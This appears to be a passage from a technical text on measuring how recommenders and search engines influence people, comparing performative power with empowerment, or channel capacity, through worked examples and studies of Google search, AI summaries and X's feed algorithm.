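Estimating empowerment over a population from logs requires three assumptions. The first is that the records include everything that affected both the platform's choices and people's responses. The second is that, within every group of people who look alike in those records, the platform used each action at least occasionally, or a model correctly predicts the responses to actions the platform never used. The third is that people's responses do not depend on how often the platform uses an action or on what it shows to others, because the maximising distribution may use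 actions far more or less often than the platform did. A randomised trial would remove the need for the first assumption, but only for the actions it included.

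## Estimating a predictor's effect on a population

Performative power is a maximum over all allowed actions, so the effect of any one of them is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator can therefore estimate this bound by measuring the steering effect of whichever allowed action is easiest to study.

The bound can be loose. In the earlier example of a video platform with four viewers, ranking 1 gives the platform its performative power of 1.5 hours a week. A trial of ranking 1 would give a lower bound of zero, because that ranking leaves average viewing unchanged. A trial of ranking 2, which is less powerful, would give a lower bound of 1.25 hours.

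Small changes are a weak test of what a firm could do. Suppose a search engine moves its first result down one place and the result loses hardly any clicks. This is equally consistent with searchers ignoring the order and with searchers always reading the top two results before choosing. In the second case, the result would lose nearly all its clicks if the search engine moved it to the second page.

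An estimate can also exceed the true effect by chance, especially when an investigator tests several actions and reports the largest effect. If six actions had no effect and each was estimated independently, the largest estimate would be more than 1.6 standard errors from zero half the time. Using the lower end of a confidence interval helps, as does retesting the action with the largest estimate on new data.

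### Swapping display slots

Outsiders can rarely run trials on a platform, but many studies have measured how much an item gains from a better display position. Hardt and colleagues' discrete display design turns such results into lower bounds on performative power.

Suppose a platform scores every item for every viewer and shows the two highest-scoring items in order. Let Y₀(u) be 1 if viewer u would choose the top item in the current order and 0 otherwise, and let Y₁(u) record whether u would choose that same item after the two swap places. The causal effect of position is

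β = | (1/|U|) Σ E[Y₁(u) − Y₀(u)] |.

If the action set includes swapping the top two items for every viewer at once, then performative power P is at least β. Let z(u) be the full list of click probabilities for viewer u. The swap displaces u by at least the change in click probability for the item that started on top. Averaged over viewers, this displacement is at least β, and P is at least the average displacement from this one action.

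Hardt and colleagues assume non-interference, meaning that a viewer who sees the same items in the same order will behave the same way, whatever other viewers see. The proof needs this assumption because studies of position usually swap items for some viewers while everybody else's page stays the same. It is plausible for advertisements beside search results, since few people know or care which ones their neighbours saw, but less plausible for videos that people discuss and send to each other.

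Hardt and colleagues apply the theorem to a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Comparing click rates in the first and second slots would be misleading, because the search engine ranks advertisements by a score, and those with higher scores may attract more clicks wherever they appear. Narayanan and Kalyanam used a regression discontinuity instead. Two advertisements with almost equal scores should be about equally attractive, yet one gets the first slot and the other the second. With the score z measured from the threshold between the slots, the regression is

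y = α + ξ·1[p = 1] + γ₁z + γ₂z·1[p = 1] + g(k),

where y is the click rate, p is the slot and g(k) allows for differences between keywords. The two γ terms let the click rate rise with the score at a different pace in each slot. What remains is ξ, the jump in clicks at the threshold, which the regression estimates from advertisements close to it.

The jump was 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about one extra click for every 208 times an advertisement appears. If each search counts as a separate viewer, performative power is at least 0.0048. That is tiny in absolute terms, but it is 21% of the average click rate in the second slot, which was 0.02326. Hardt and colleagues consider this a substantial ability to shape what people click.

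The regression estimate may not apply to the theorem's action. The regression measures the effect of position for near-ties, while the action swaps the top two items for everyone, including people for whom one item is a much better match. If position matters less to those people, the average effect is below 0.0048.

### Rearranging Google's results at random

The Google Shopping case depended partly on an analysis of how position affects clicks, and Google's appeal alleged errors in the method. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a randomised trial to measure this effect that did not require Google's cooperation. Between September 2023 and January 2024, their Chrome extension, Powermeter, recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants. They discarded each participant's first four days, when people might still be thinking about the study, and any clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably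 identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google and the rest on Bing.

When a participant searched, the extension hid the page, applied one of seven arrangements chosen at random, and revealed the page, in about 40 milliseconds. One of the seven was Google's own page, unchanged. Repeating a search brought back the same arrangement, so the results didn't move when a participant reloaded the page. The extension did not record the search terms or the site the participant visited.

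| Change | Result moved down | Change in its share of clicks | Proportion of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: swap results 1 and 2 | First | −0.19 | 44% |
| Google: swap results 1 and 3 | First | −0.27 | 63% |
| Google: swap results 2 and 3 | Second | −0.06 | 39% |
| Bing: swap results 1 and 2 | First | −0.26 | 53% |

The first row shows the fall from 43% to 24% in the search engine example. The Bing figures come from only about 600 searches. On average, whichever result the extension put on top got the most clicks, but Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than the other results did. So people responded to both the position and the result itself.

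These are percentages of clicks, because the extension sent a record only when a participant clicked something. If half of all searches ended without a click, and the swap didn't change that, the first result would lose 9.5 clicks per 100 searches instead of 19.

As printed, the paper's theorem puts performative power at or above the largest signed change, which is uninformative here because the changes are negative. The proof uses absolute values, so the bound should too. For clicks on Google's first result, performative power is then at least 0.27 if the action set includes swapping the first and third results, compared with the earlier bound of 0.19 for swapping the first and second.

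The other arrangements concerned advertisements and shopping boxes, the panels of products that Google shows for some searches. Powermeter could hide these but not add them, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated the effect of adding a box by comparing pages that kept it with pages where the extension had hidden it. On searches with a shopping box, they found the following effects on the first result:

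| Change | Proportion of the first result's clicks lost |
|---|---|
| Add the box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and advertisements and move the result down one place | 66% |

Only 3.2% of the recorded events came from searches with a shopping box. That is fewer than 2,000 clicks across seven arrangements, so these percentages are much less certain than the 44% for a simple swap. They also have a different baseline, a page without the box or without both the box and the advertisements. This baseline suits the Shopping case, where the complaint was that Google had introduced the boxes and demoted its rivals, but the resulting percentages do not measure how far Google could move people from the page it shows now.

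Keeping the changes mild seems to have worked, since Powermeter's early testers gave no sign of noticing them. By contrast, an experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. But because Powermeter's changes were mild, the resulting bound may be far below the effect Google could have.

### From clicks to a rival's traffic

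A comparison-shopping site cares about its total number of visitors, and some of them don't come from Google. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extend their result to total traffic in a thought experiment:

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30.

The first 0.8 is the assumed share of the site's visitors who arrive through Google, though the Commission's decision reported shares of up to 82% for such sites in Europe. The 0.7 is the assumed share of those visits that happen while the site is among the top two results. The 0.66 is the largest measured loss for a first result. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a second result would lose 20% less and, to be cautious, apply this reduction to both positions. The simple swaps give this some support, since the second result lost 39% of its clicks and the first 44%. On these figures, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

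The 30% estimate changes considerably with the inputs. The 66% includes the effect of advertisements, which were not part of the conduct in the Shopping case. Using the 53% for the shopping box and the lower position instead gives 24% of traffic. If the site were in the top two for 40% of its Google visits instead of 70%, the original 30% would drop to 17%. The calculation also assumes that people who miss the link don't reach the site some other way, such as by typing its address. But Google often moved rivals down by several places, which would probably reduce their traffic more than a move of one place. The 30% is best treated as an illustration of how to combine a trial with traffic data.

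### AI answers above the results

Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. Panellists clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on the results page in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

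This is an association, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, and people may be less likely to click after asking a question that has a short answer. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for each panellist's habits, but they could not control for everything a person wanted from a search. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary by then.

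A trial can remove the summaries for randomly chosen people. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. They compared 396 people who used Google as normal with 374 whose extension removed the summaries and left no gap on the page. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on outside sites per search, and people who didn't made 0.61. The summaries therefore cut these clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches with no click on an outside site from 54% to 72%. In a later account of the trial, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

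Searches that did not trigger a summary served as a check on the trial. The extension changed nothing on those searches, so the two groups should have behaved alike, and they did, with 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. Hiding a summary lower down made no difference, but Google did not place summaries at random, so differences between the searches may explain part of this.

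The simple comparison would have given almost the same result as the trial. Among people who used Google as normal, clicks were 40% lower on searches with a summary than on searches without one, and the causal effect was 38%. The difference between the two kinds of search therefore hardly mattered in this sample. Nobody could have known that without the trial, and it may not hold for Chapekis and colleagues' panel, which they observed a year earlier and whose clicks they counted differently.

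Studies that use the timing of a rollout fall between the panel and the trial. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates the effect of Google's summaries on visits to Wikipedia. Many of the searches involved never showed a summary, which dilutes the estimate if the effects all go in the same direction. Agarwal and Sen warn that such studies cannot rule out other events that changed traffic at the same time.

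An AI answer doesn't always reduce reading. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial of 37,561 readers who used the search box on The Washington Post's website between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The newspaper showed 26,639 of them ordinary results and the other 10,922 the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

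| Outcome | Effect of adding the AI answer |
|---|---|
| Searches per reader | +29% |
| Articles opened per search | −18% |
| Articles opened per reader | +6% |
| Time on site per reader | +13% |
| Information per reader, including AI answers | +82% |
| Information on widely read topics per reader, including AI answers | +69% |

Readers with the AI answer also covered more topics. The effective number of topics, which is higher when someone's reading is spread more evenly over more topics, rose from 4.58 to 5.55 for the average reader. The ten most popular topics fell from 41.1% to 36.7% of everything the group consumed, while the share of readers who encountered any widely read topic rose from 37% to 55%. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI search can broaden what each person reads and still give readers more in common.

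Much of this depends on counting an answer as consumed once it appears on the screen, whether or not the reader looks at it. If only opened articles count, the share of readers who encountered a widely read topic was about the same without the answers (36.9%) as with them (35.1%). The increase in information is likewise only 6% for articles, compared with 82% when answers are included. As in the earlier examples of viewers and creators, the size of the effect depends on which outcome the investigator records.

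Lee and colleagues also measured what people did immediately after a search. Clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points and browsing elsewhere on the site by 5, while clicks on cited articles rose by 14 and follow-up searches by 11. These changes are harder to interpret than the totals per reader. People with the AI answer searched more often, so the two groups may have been searching for different things, even though readers were randomly assigned to them.

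In the Post's trial, a follow-up search led back to the Post's own articles. A person who searches again on Google may never visit a publisher, which may partly explain why the effects on reading differed. Lee and colleagues caution that the effects may depend on who runs the search service.

### Small and unrepresentative samples

Tens of thousands of clicks give a precise estimate of position's effect on Powermeter's 85 participants, but much less information about anyone else. If the effect varies from person to person, 85 people are a small sample however often each one searches. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they could reach personally or by email, and describe them as a convenience sample.

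Researchers can reweight the data to match the population of interest. Suppose a search result loses 15 clicks in 100 among younger people and 25 among older people when it is moved down. A sample that is 80% young would give an average loss of 17. If the population is split evenly between the two groups, giving older participants more weight corrects the average to 20. The method works only for characteristics that the researchers recorded, which for Powermeter were age and language.

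The Commission's decision provides further reassurance from independent data, reporting an effect in the UK similar in size to Powermeter's for a drop of two places. Agarwal and Sen recruited participants through a paid survey site and required them to use Chrome as their only browser. Like Powermeter, their extension worked only on desktop computers, so neither trial measures phone use.

Dropout can also undo the randomisation if one version of a page drives more people away. Agarwal and Sen had a third group whose searches all went to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many of these participants uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed clicked on far fewer publishers' links, but they may have been people who already liked AI answers, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory. Dropout was similar in their two main groups.

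### Effects that spread between people

A trial that changes the page for a few hundred people leaves everyone else's page alone, whereas performative power concerns what happens when a firm makes the change for everybody. The two can be very different. Suppose the chance that someone watches a political video is

0.2 + 0.1 × (1 if their own feed promotes political videos, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × (the share of all viewers whose feeds promote them),

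where the last term arises because creators make more political videos when more feeds promote them. In a small trial that share stays near zero, and promotion raises viewing by 10 percentage points. Promoting the videos to everybody would raise it by 40.

A small trial can also overstate the effect of the full change. If an app recommends a quiet restaurant to a few people, they get a table, but if it recommends the restaurant to the whole city, most people find it full and eat elsewhere. In that case, the trial's result would not be a lower bound on performative power.

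Even for clicks on search results, non-interference is a safe assumption only in the short run. Removing AI summaries for a few hundred people for two weeks makes no difference to any publisher's income. But if summaries reduce visits everywhere, publishers may write less or withhold their articles from AI systems, and Agarwal and Sen note that the AI answers could then get worse.

The problem is much more serious for social media, where people see what others post. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Most of the five rankings they tried promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines. On average, the rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5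 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because creators would have a reason to write different posts and users would influence one another. This is plausible, but their trial could not test it.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as towns or clusters of friends, so that most of the people who affect one another see the same version. Independent researchers can seldom do this on a commercial platform. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives. Mock websites give researchers a lot of control but are unlike real use, and simulations depend on assumptions that often can't be tested. Browser extensions reach real users but change only what each participant sees. Platforms sometimes work with academics, but they choose the researchers and the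 topics.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build feeds, apps and moderation services that real people use. A researcher could in principle offer one ranking to a whole community. The result would describe that community but would not give a lower bound on the performative power of Facebook or X, because they have different users and different actions available.

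### Effects that take time

The length of a study can change even the direction of the effect it finds. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed 45,386 US households as some began using ChatGPT. Compared with households that started later, new users at first searched more on Google, Bing and Yahoo, but after 20 to 30 weeks their searches had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average. Researchers who stopped after the first few weeks would have concluded that ChatGPT increases ordinary searching.

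Households chose when to start using ChatGPT, and whatever prompted them may also have changed how they searched. Shi and colleagues therefore also used a change that OpenAI made on 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Compared with users of Google's Gemini, existing ChatGPT users without an account used ChatGPT more, but showed no detectable overall change in ordinary searches. That average combined a 36% drop among households that had previously searched little with an uncertain estimated increase among heavy searchers.

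A predictor's effects can also persist after it is removed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Some participants had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

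| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Hold a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

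All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off were. About three times as many people had started with the algorithm, so a smaller sample does not explain the lack of significant changes from switching it off. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. However, the two groups of users had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in how easily a feed could influence them.

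When estimating performative power, a person's potential outcome under a chronological feed depends on what they saw before. An investigator who took today's algorithmic feed as the baseline and tested only a return to chronological order would have found almost no effect on political attitudes, even if the algorithm had changed those attitudes when people first used it. Comparing people who have never used a predictor with people who have just started avoids this problem, but an established platform may have few such people left.

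Longer trials capture more of a slow effect but lose more participants. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the one before the election and 3,739 to the last, about four months after most people had joined. They found no sign that dropout differed between the rankings, and suspect the trial lasted long enough for people's behaviour to settle. A platform could avoid most of the dropout by keeping a random group of users on the old version for a year or more, because those users would not have to install or remember anything.

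## Both measures computed on the same predictor and population

The distribution map is a channel from a firm's choice of predictor to the behaviour of one person drawn at random from the population. If the firm observes the behaviour, the capacity of this channel is the firm's empowerment over the population. To compute performative power for the same case, we set the distance to 1 when a person's behaviour changes and 0 when it doesn't, so average displacement is the share of people who change. Clicks depend partly on chance, so for them we use the change in a searcher's click probability as the distance, and we assume that every searcher has the same probabilities.

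### Two radii

Capacity depends on how different the rows are from one another. The relevant measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible behaviours y. It is the number of extra bits per observation that a clerk needs to record data from P with a code designed for Q. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates the same quantity, d(a), for each action.

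Suppose the clerk has to record clicks on result A without knowing whether the search engine has A or B on top. A code designed for a click rate of 43% would be wasteful when the rate is 24%, and the reverse. The best compromise is a code designed for 33.3%, which wastes 0.0295 bits per search under either order. That is also the capacity of the channel. The two numbers always agree:

C = min over Q of max over f of D(P_f‖Q),

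where P_f is the distribution of behaviour under predictor f. *Double Descent Risk and Volume Saturation Effects* (2020) states this result under its usual name, the redundancy-capacity theorem, and credits Clarke and Barron. In geometric terms, capacity is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every distribution the firm can produce, with Kullback-Leibler divergence in place of distance.

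If the engine can also swap its first and third results, which lowers A's click rate to 16%, the centre of the ball moves to 28.9% and the radius grows to 0.065 bits. The 24% row is then well inside the ball, only 0.009 bits from the centre, so removing the order that produces it from the action set would not change the capacity.

Performative power, P, also limits how far the distributions can spread, but it limits their Wasserstein distance from the baseline. This distance is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into another. Hardt and colleagues prove the limit by moving each person from their old behaviour to their new behaviour. This turns the old distribution into the new one, and the average movement is exactly the average displacement, so the Wasserstein distance can't be greater than that. No available predictor can therefore produce a distribution further than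 P from the current one. The distributions produced by two alternative predictors can be up to 2P apart, because each can be up to P from the baseline.

With the current page as the baseline, the engine can change A's click rate by up to 27 percentage points. If the baseline were instead the page with A in second place, the largest change would be 19 points, from 24% to 43%. The capacity would still be 0.065 bits, because it doesn't depend on which page is the baseline.

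### A limit on the shift

Standard results in information theory imply that the capacity limits how far the firm can shift the distribution of behaviour. This limit is not a theorem from the literature on either measure.

It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. For a click, this is just the difference between the two click rates. When behaviour either changes or doesn't, total variation is also the Wasserstein distance. Pinsker's inequality relates it to divergence:

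TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q) / 2),

with D in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). By the redundancy-capacity theorem, every distribution the firm can produce is within C of the centre, so its total variation from the centre is at most √(C/2). If the baseline φ is one of the firm's options, the same is true of P_φ. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so for any predictor f

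TV(P_f, P_φ) ≤ √(C/2) + √(C/2) = √(2C).

The intermediate step through total variation is necessary because divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Divergence is also asymmetric, at 0.125 bits from the 43% row to the 24% row and 0.114 bits in the other direction. Both values are about four times the radius, while two points in an ordinary ball are at most twice the radius apart.

For the search engine with two orders, C is 0.0205 nats and the limit is 0.202. The real shift is 0.19, so the limit is fairly tight. Here are the published swaps from the randomised trial by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, with the click rates worked out from the rounded figures given earlier and each swap treated as a choice between two pages:

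| Swap | Click rate of the result moved down | Shift | Capacity (bits) | Limit on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, results 2 and 3 | 15% to 9% | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| Google, results 1 and 2 | 43% to 24% | 0.19 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| Bing, results 1 and 2 | 49% to 23% | 0.26 | 0.054 | 0.27 |
| Google, results 1 and 3 | 43% to 16% | 0.27 | 0.065 | 0.30 |

The two measures put these four swaps in the same order, but on very different scales. For small shifts, the capacity in bits is approximately

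C ≈ δ² / (8 ln 2 · p(1 − p)),

where δ is the shift and p is the click rate halfway between the two. Halving the shift therefore divides the capacity by about four. This is why 0.03 bits looks negligible even though it corresponds to a page losing 44% of its clicks. Anyone who reads a capacity in bits as though it were a percentage of people will badly underestimate small values.

The limit holds only if the action set includes the baseline. Suppose a navigation service currently sends all drivers over one bridge, and an investigator considers one alternative, sending them all over another. If the action set contains only the alternative, the service has no choice to make, so the capacity is zero. Performative power is 1, because every driver would change bridges. Adding the current rule to the action set raises the capacity to one bit and leaves performative power at 1.

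Pinsker's inequality also becomes useless at higher capacities. At 0.72 bits the limit reaches 1, which is the largest total variation there can be. A sharper limit comes from considering an observer who sees one person's behaviour and guesses which of two equally likely predictors the firm used. If the total variation between them is δ, the best guesser is right with probability (1 + δ)/2. Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are that accurate, then gives

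C ≥ 1 − h((1 − δ)/2) bits,

where h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. With a capacity of 0.72 bits, the firm can shift at most 90% of the distribution. A complete shift, in which no behaviour that occurs under one predictor ever occurs under the other, requires at least one bit.

The limit depends on how distance is measured. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) defines total variation as the sum of all absolute differences in probability, which is twice the value used here. Hardt and colleagues use the same sum for the full list of click probabilities, so the limit for their version doubles to 2√(2C). If behaviour is a quantity such as weekly hours of viewing, the original limit must be multiplied by the largest possible distance between two outcomes. If viewing ranges from 0 to 40 hours, a capacity of 0.0295 bits limits the average shift to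 8.1 hours. If there is no largest distance, capacity does not limit the average shift, because a very small share of people could move extremely far.

### One arrangement for many searches

The 0.0295 bits describe what one search reveals about the order on the page. A search engine normally applies a ranking to a great many searches, and it can look at all the results together. Suppose it chooses an order once, uses it for N searches whose outcomes are independent of one another, and counts the clicks on A:

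| Searches under one order | Information about the order (bits) | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

After 100 searches, an observer who guesses "A on top" whenever A has at least 34 clicks is right 97.9% of the time, compared with 59.5% after a single search. Each searcher is as responsive as before. The observer gets more information because the luck in individual clicks averages out over many searches.

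The information can't exceed one bit because the engine makes only one choice between two orders, but the number of people affected grows with the number of searches. In a million searches, the swap changes the outcome of about 190,000, yet the information is practically the same as for a thousand searches.

If the engine could choose the order separately for each search, the capacities of the individual searches would add up. A hundred searches would then have a capacity of 2.95 bits, more than three times the capacity under a single order, while the largest average displacement would still be 0.19. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that capacity, in practical terms, describes coding over repeated uses. That suits an agent that acts repeatedly much better than a firm that changes its ranking algorithm once a year, so anyone quoting a capacity for such a firm needs to say whether it refers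 to one person or to everyone the change reached.

Independence also matters, and it is a stronger condition than non-interference. Even if the order shown in one search doesn't affect behaviour in another, the same person's searches may be alike because their tastes stay the same. In the extreme case, the outcomes of all 100 searches would always match, so 99 would add no information and the total would stay at 0.0295 bits. The average displacement would be 0.19 whether or not the searches were independent.

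With more than two options, the information can keep growing. Suppose the engine can set A's click rate anywhere from 24% to 43% by adjusting how often it swaps the results. More searches then allow an observer to tell apart settings that are closer together. *Double Descent Risk and Volume Saturation Effects* gives the growth for a predictor with D continuously adjustable settings and N observations, which for large N is

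C ≈ (D/2) log₂ N, plus terms that do not depend on N.

For the engine's one setting, every fourfold increase in searches adds about one bit. A recommender with 50 independent settings would gain about 50 bits from the same increase. A larger population doesn't make the average person move any further in either case.

A comparison of two platforms by capacity could reflect only which has more users. Calculating both capacities for one randomly chosen person avoids this problem, and the limit √(2C) should also use that single-person capacity. The formula gives 1.13 for the count from 100 searches, which is too high to rule out any possible value.

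### Opposite rankings

Even for a single person, with only two pages and two outcomes, the measures can disagree about which of two predictors has more influence. Suppose nobody clicks an obscure page unless a search engine promotes it, and 10% of searchers click it when it is promoted. The average displacement is 0.10, about half that of the swap between A and B, but the capacity is 0.055 bits, nearly twice that of the swap.

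This is because divergence heavily weights outcomes that would otherwise be rare. An observer who sees somebody click the obscure page knows for certain that the engine promoted it, but one who sees a click on A learns only that A was somewhat more likely to have been on top, because plenty of people click A in either position.

A large number of options makes the disagreement much greater. Suppose an online shop can recommend any one of 2²⁰ products, a little over a million. A tenth of its customers buy whatever it recommends. The others buy nothing, and without a recommendation nobody buys anything. Compare this with the navigation service that can send every driver over either of two bridges:

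| Predictor | Capacity (bits) | Performative power |
|---|---|---|
| Shop with 2²⁰ possible recommendations | 2 | 0.1 |
| Navigation service with two bridges | 1 | 1 |

Each sale identifies one of 2²⁰ products, which is worth 20 bits, and a sale happens one time in ten, so the capacity is 0.1 × 20 = 2 bits. The bridge is a noiseless channel with two options. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) also gives one bit for such a channel, reached by using both options equally often. The shop has twice as much influence as the navigation service by capacity, but a tenth as much by performative power.

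Each doubling of the shop's catalogue adds a tenth of a bit to its capacity but affects no additional customers. With 1,024 products, the shop would tie with the navigation service on capacity. With fewer, the shop would rank below the service on both measures.

The shop's capacity also depends on how finely the observer records the outcome. If the observer records only whether a customer bought something, and the shop can also recommend nothing, its capacity falls from 2 bits to 0.055 bits, the same as the obscure page's. Customers behave the same way in both versions, and performative power stays at 0.1. An average displacement based on how much the products differ would change with the finer record, but the all-or-nothing distance used here does not.

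There is a limit on how large the capacity can be when few people move. Start from what a person does under the baseline, which tells an observer nothing about the firm's choice. To describe what the same person does under another predictor, one has to say whether the behaviour changed and, if it did, which of the other outcomes replaced it. With K possible outcomes and performative power of at most one half,

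C ≤ h(P) + P log₂(K − 1).

The shop has 2²⁰ + 1 possible outcomes, including no purchase, so by the formula its capacity is at most 2.47 bits. A firm with the same performative power but only two outcomes would have a capacity of at most 0.47 bits. Capacity can therefore be high while performative power is low only if there are many possible outcomes, as there usually are for recommenders and search engines.

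If performative power is zero, the formula gives a capacity of zero as well. The reverse isn't true.

### Two groups trade places

Suppose a video platform has two groups of viewers of equal size. Under its current ranking, the first group watches cookery and the second watches football. Under the alternative ranking, they swap. Every viewer changes what they watch, so performative power is 1.

A randomly chosen viewer watches cookery half the time under either ranking, so the two rows of the channel are identical and its capacity is zero. Observing more viewers doesn't help, because the audience divides evenly whichever ranking the platform uses. The limit on the shift still holds, since the distribution has not moved, but we can't infer from it how many people have changed.

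The Wasserstein distance is also zero, as it was when Ana and Ben exchanged viewing hours. Hardt and colleagues' proof compares the two distributions by moving each person to their own new behaviour, which in this case adds up to a large distance even though the distributions are identical.

An observer who can tell which group a viewer belongs to sees the change immediately, and the capacity rises to one bit. This case resembles that of the agent whose left and right controls were reversed in half of its starting states. If the observer identifies the group correctly only 90% of the time, the capacity is 0.53 bits.

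A modest imbalance between the groups, as a real audience might have, hardly changes the result. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of the audience, the share watching cookery falls from 60% to 40%. The capacity for one anonymous viewer is 0.029 bits, almost exactly that of the search engine's swap, even though the video platform moves every viewer and the search engine moves only 19 searches in every 100.

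The imbalance does matter when the observer can count many viewers. A sample of 100 would give about 0.9 bits, but an observer who saw only the totals would still think that just a fifth of the audience had changed. To detect the rest, the observer has to follow the same people, or at least members of the same group, from one ranking to the other. The data must therefore include something the predictor can't change, such as a user number or an age group, so that the observer can compare only people who share it.

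Performative power detects the exchange because it compares potential outcomes for each person. A randomised trial that reported only overall viewing figures would miss the exchange and give a lower bound of zero, as with ranking 1 earlier.

### People the predictor never observes

So far the channel's output has been people's behaviour. Salge and colleagues define empowerment with the agent's own sensor readings as the output, and a firm might not observe the people it affects.

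Suppose a forecaster announces each Friday whether a beach will be quiet or crowded on Saturday. A thousand people plan to go. They all go if the forecaster says "quiet", but 300 of them stay at home if it says "crowded". The forecaster collects no data about what happens next. With "quiet" as the baseline, performative power over the thousand people is 0.30. The forecaster's empowerment is zero because its records are the same whatever it announces.

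The forecaster has an influence that it can't sense, like the patient who can make a neuron fire but never perceives any effect. Its empowerment of zero therefore doesn't mean that the forecast has no effect on anyone.

If the forecaster installs a reliable counter at the entrance to the beach, its empowerment rises from zero to one bit, because a count of 1,000 means it announced "quiet" and a count of 700 means it announced "crowded". If the counter works on only half of all Saturdays, regardless of the forecast, the forecaster's empowerment is half a bit. Three hundred people change their plans in each case.

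An outside investigator who surveys the thousand people can calculate a capacity without the forecaster's data. For one randomly chosen person it is 0.18 bits. The channel in this survey ends with the people, while the one that defines the forecaster's empowerment ends at its sensors. If everything the forecaster senses about its action comes through people's behaviour, its empowerment can't exceed the capacity of the channel from its action to that behaviour, because processing or losing data along the way can't add information.

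A firm that records its own choice is an exception, because that information doesn't come through anyone's behaviour. If the firm keeps a copy of every forecast it announces and counts the copy as a sensor reading, it has one bit of empowerment even if nobody reads the forecasts.

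## What a high or low value allows one to conclude

Channel capacity guarantees a rate of reliable signalling over many uses. A firm that ranks search results or scores loan applicants usually wants accurate predictions or revenue instead, so a limit on how much it could gain by changing people would be more useful. Hardt and colleagues prove such a limit for performative power, and a similar one follows from capacity.

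### What a firm can gain by steering

The performative risk PR(θ) is the average error of predictor θ on the population that results from deploying it. A firm can lower this risk by learning from data collected under an earlier predictor φ, or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

A firm that only learns picks θ_SL, the predictor with the smallest error on that data, Risk(θ, D(φ)). A firm that also steers picks θ_PO, the predictor with the smallest performative risk. To find it, the firm needs experiments or a model of how people respond. Hardt and colleagues prove that the difference is limited:

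PR(θ_SL) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ 4LP.

Here P is performative power over the whole data point, and the action set contains every predictor the firm might choose. L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between two data points.

A short proof splits the left-hand side into three parts:

1. the change in θ_SL's error when the data change from D(φ) to D(θ_SL);
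2. the error of θ_SL minus the error of θ_PO, both on D(φ);
3. the change in θ_PO's error when the data change from D(θ_PO) to D(φ).

The second part can't be positive, because θ_SL has the lowest error on D(φ). In each of the other two, the predictor stays the same and only the data change, so each is at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. That distance is at most 2P, so the two parts add up to at most 4LP. If the firm learns from data produced by the current predictor, both distances are at most P and the sum is at most 2LP.

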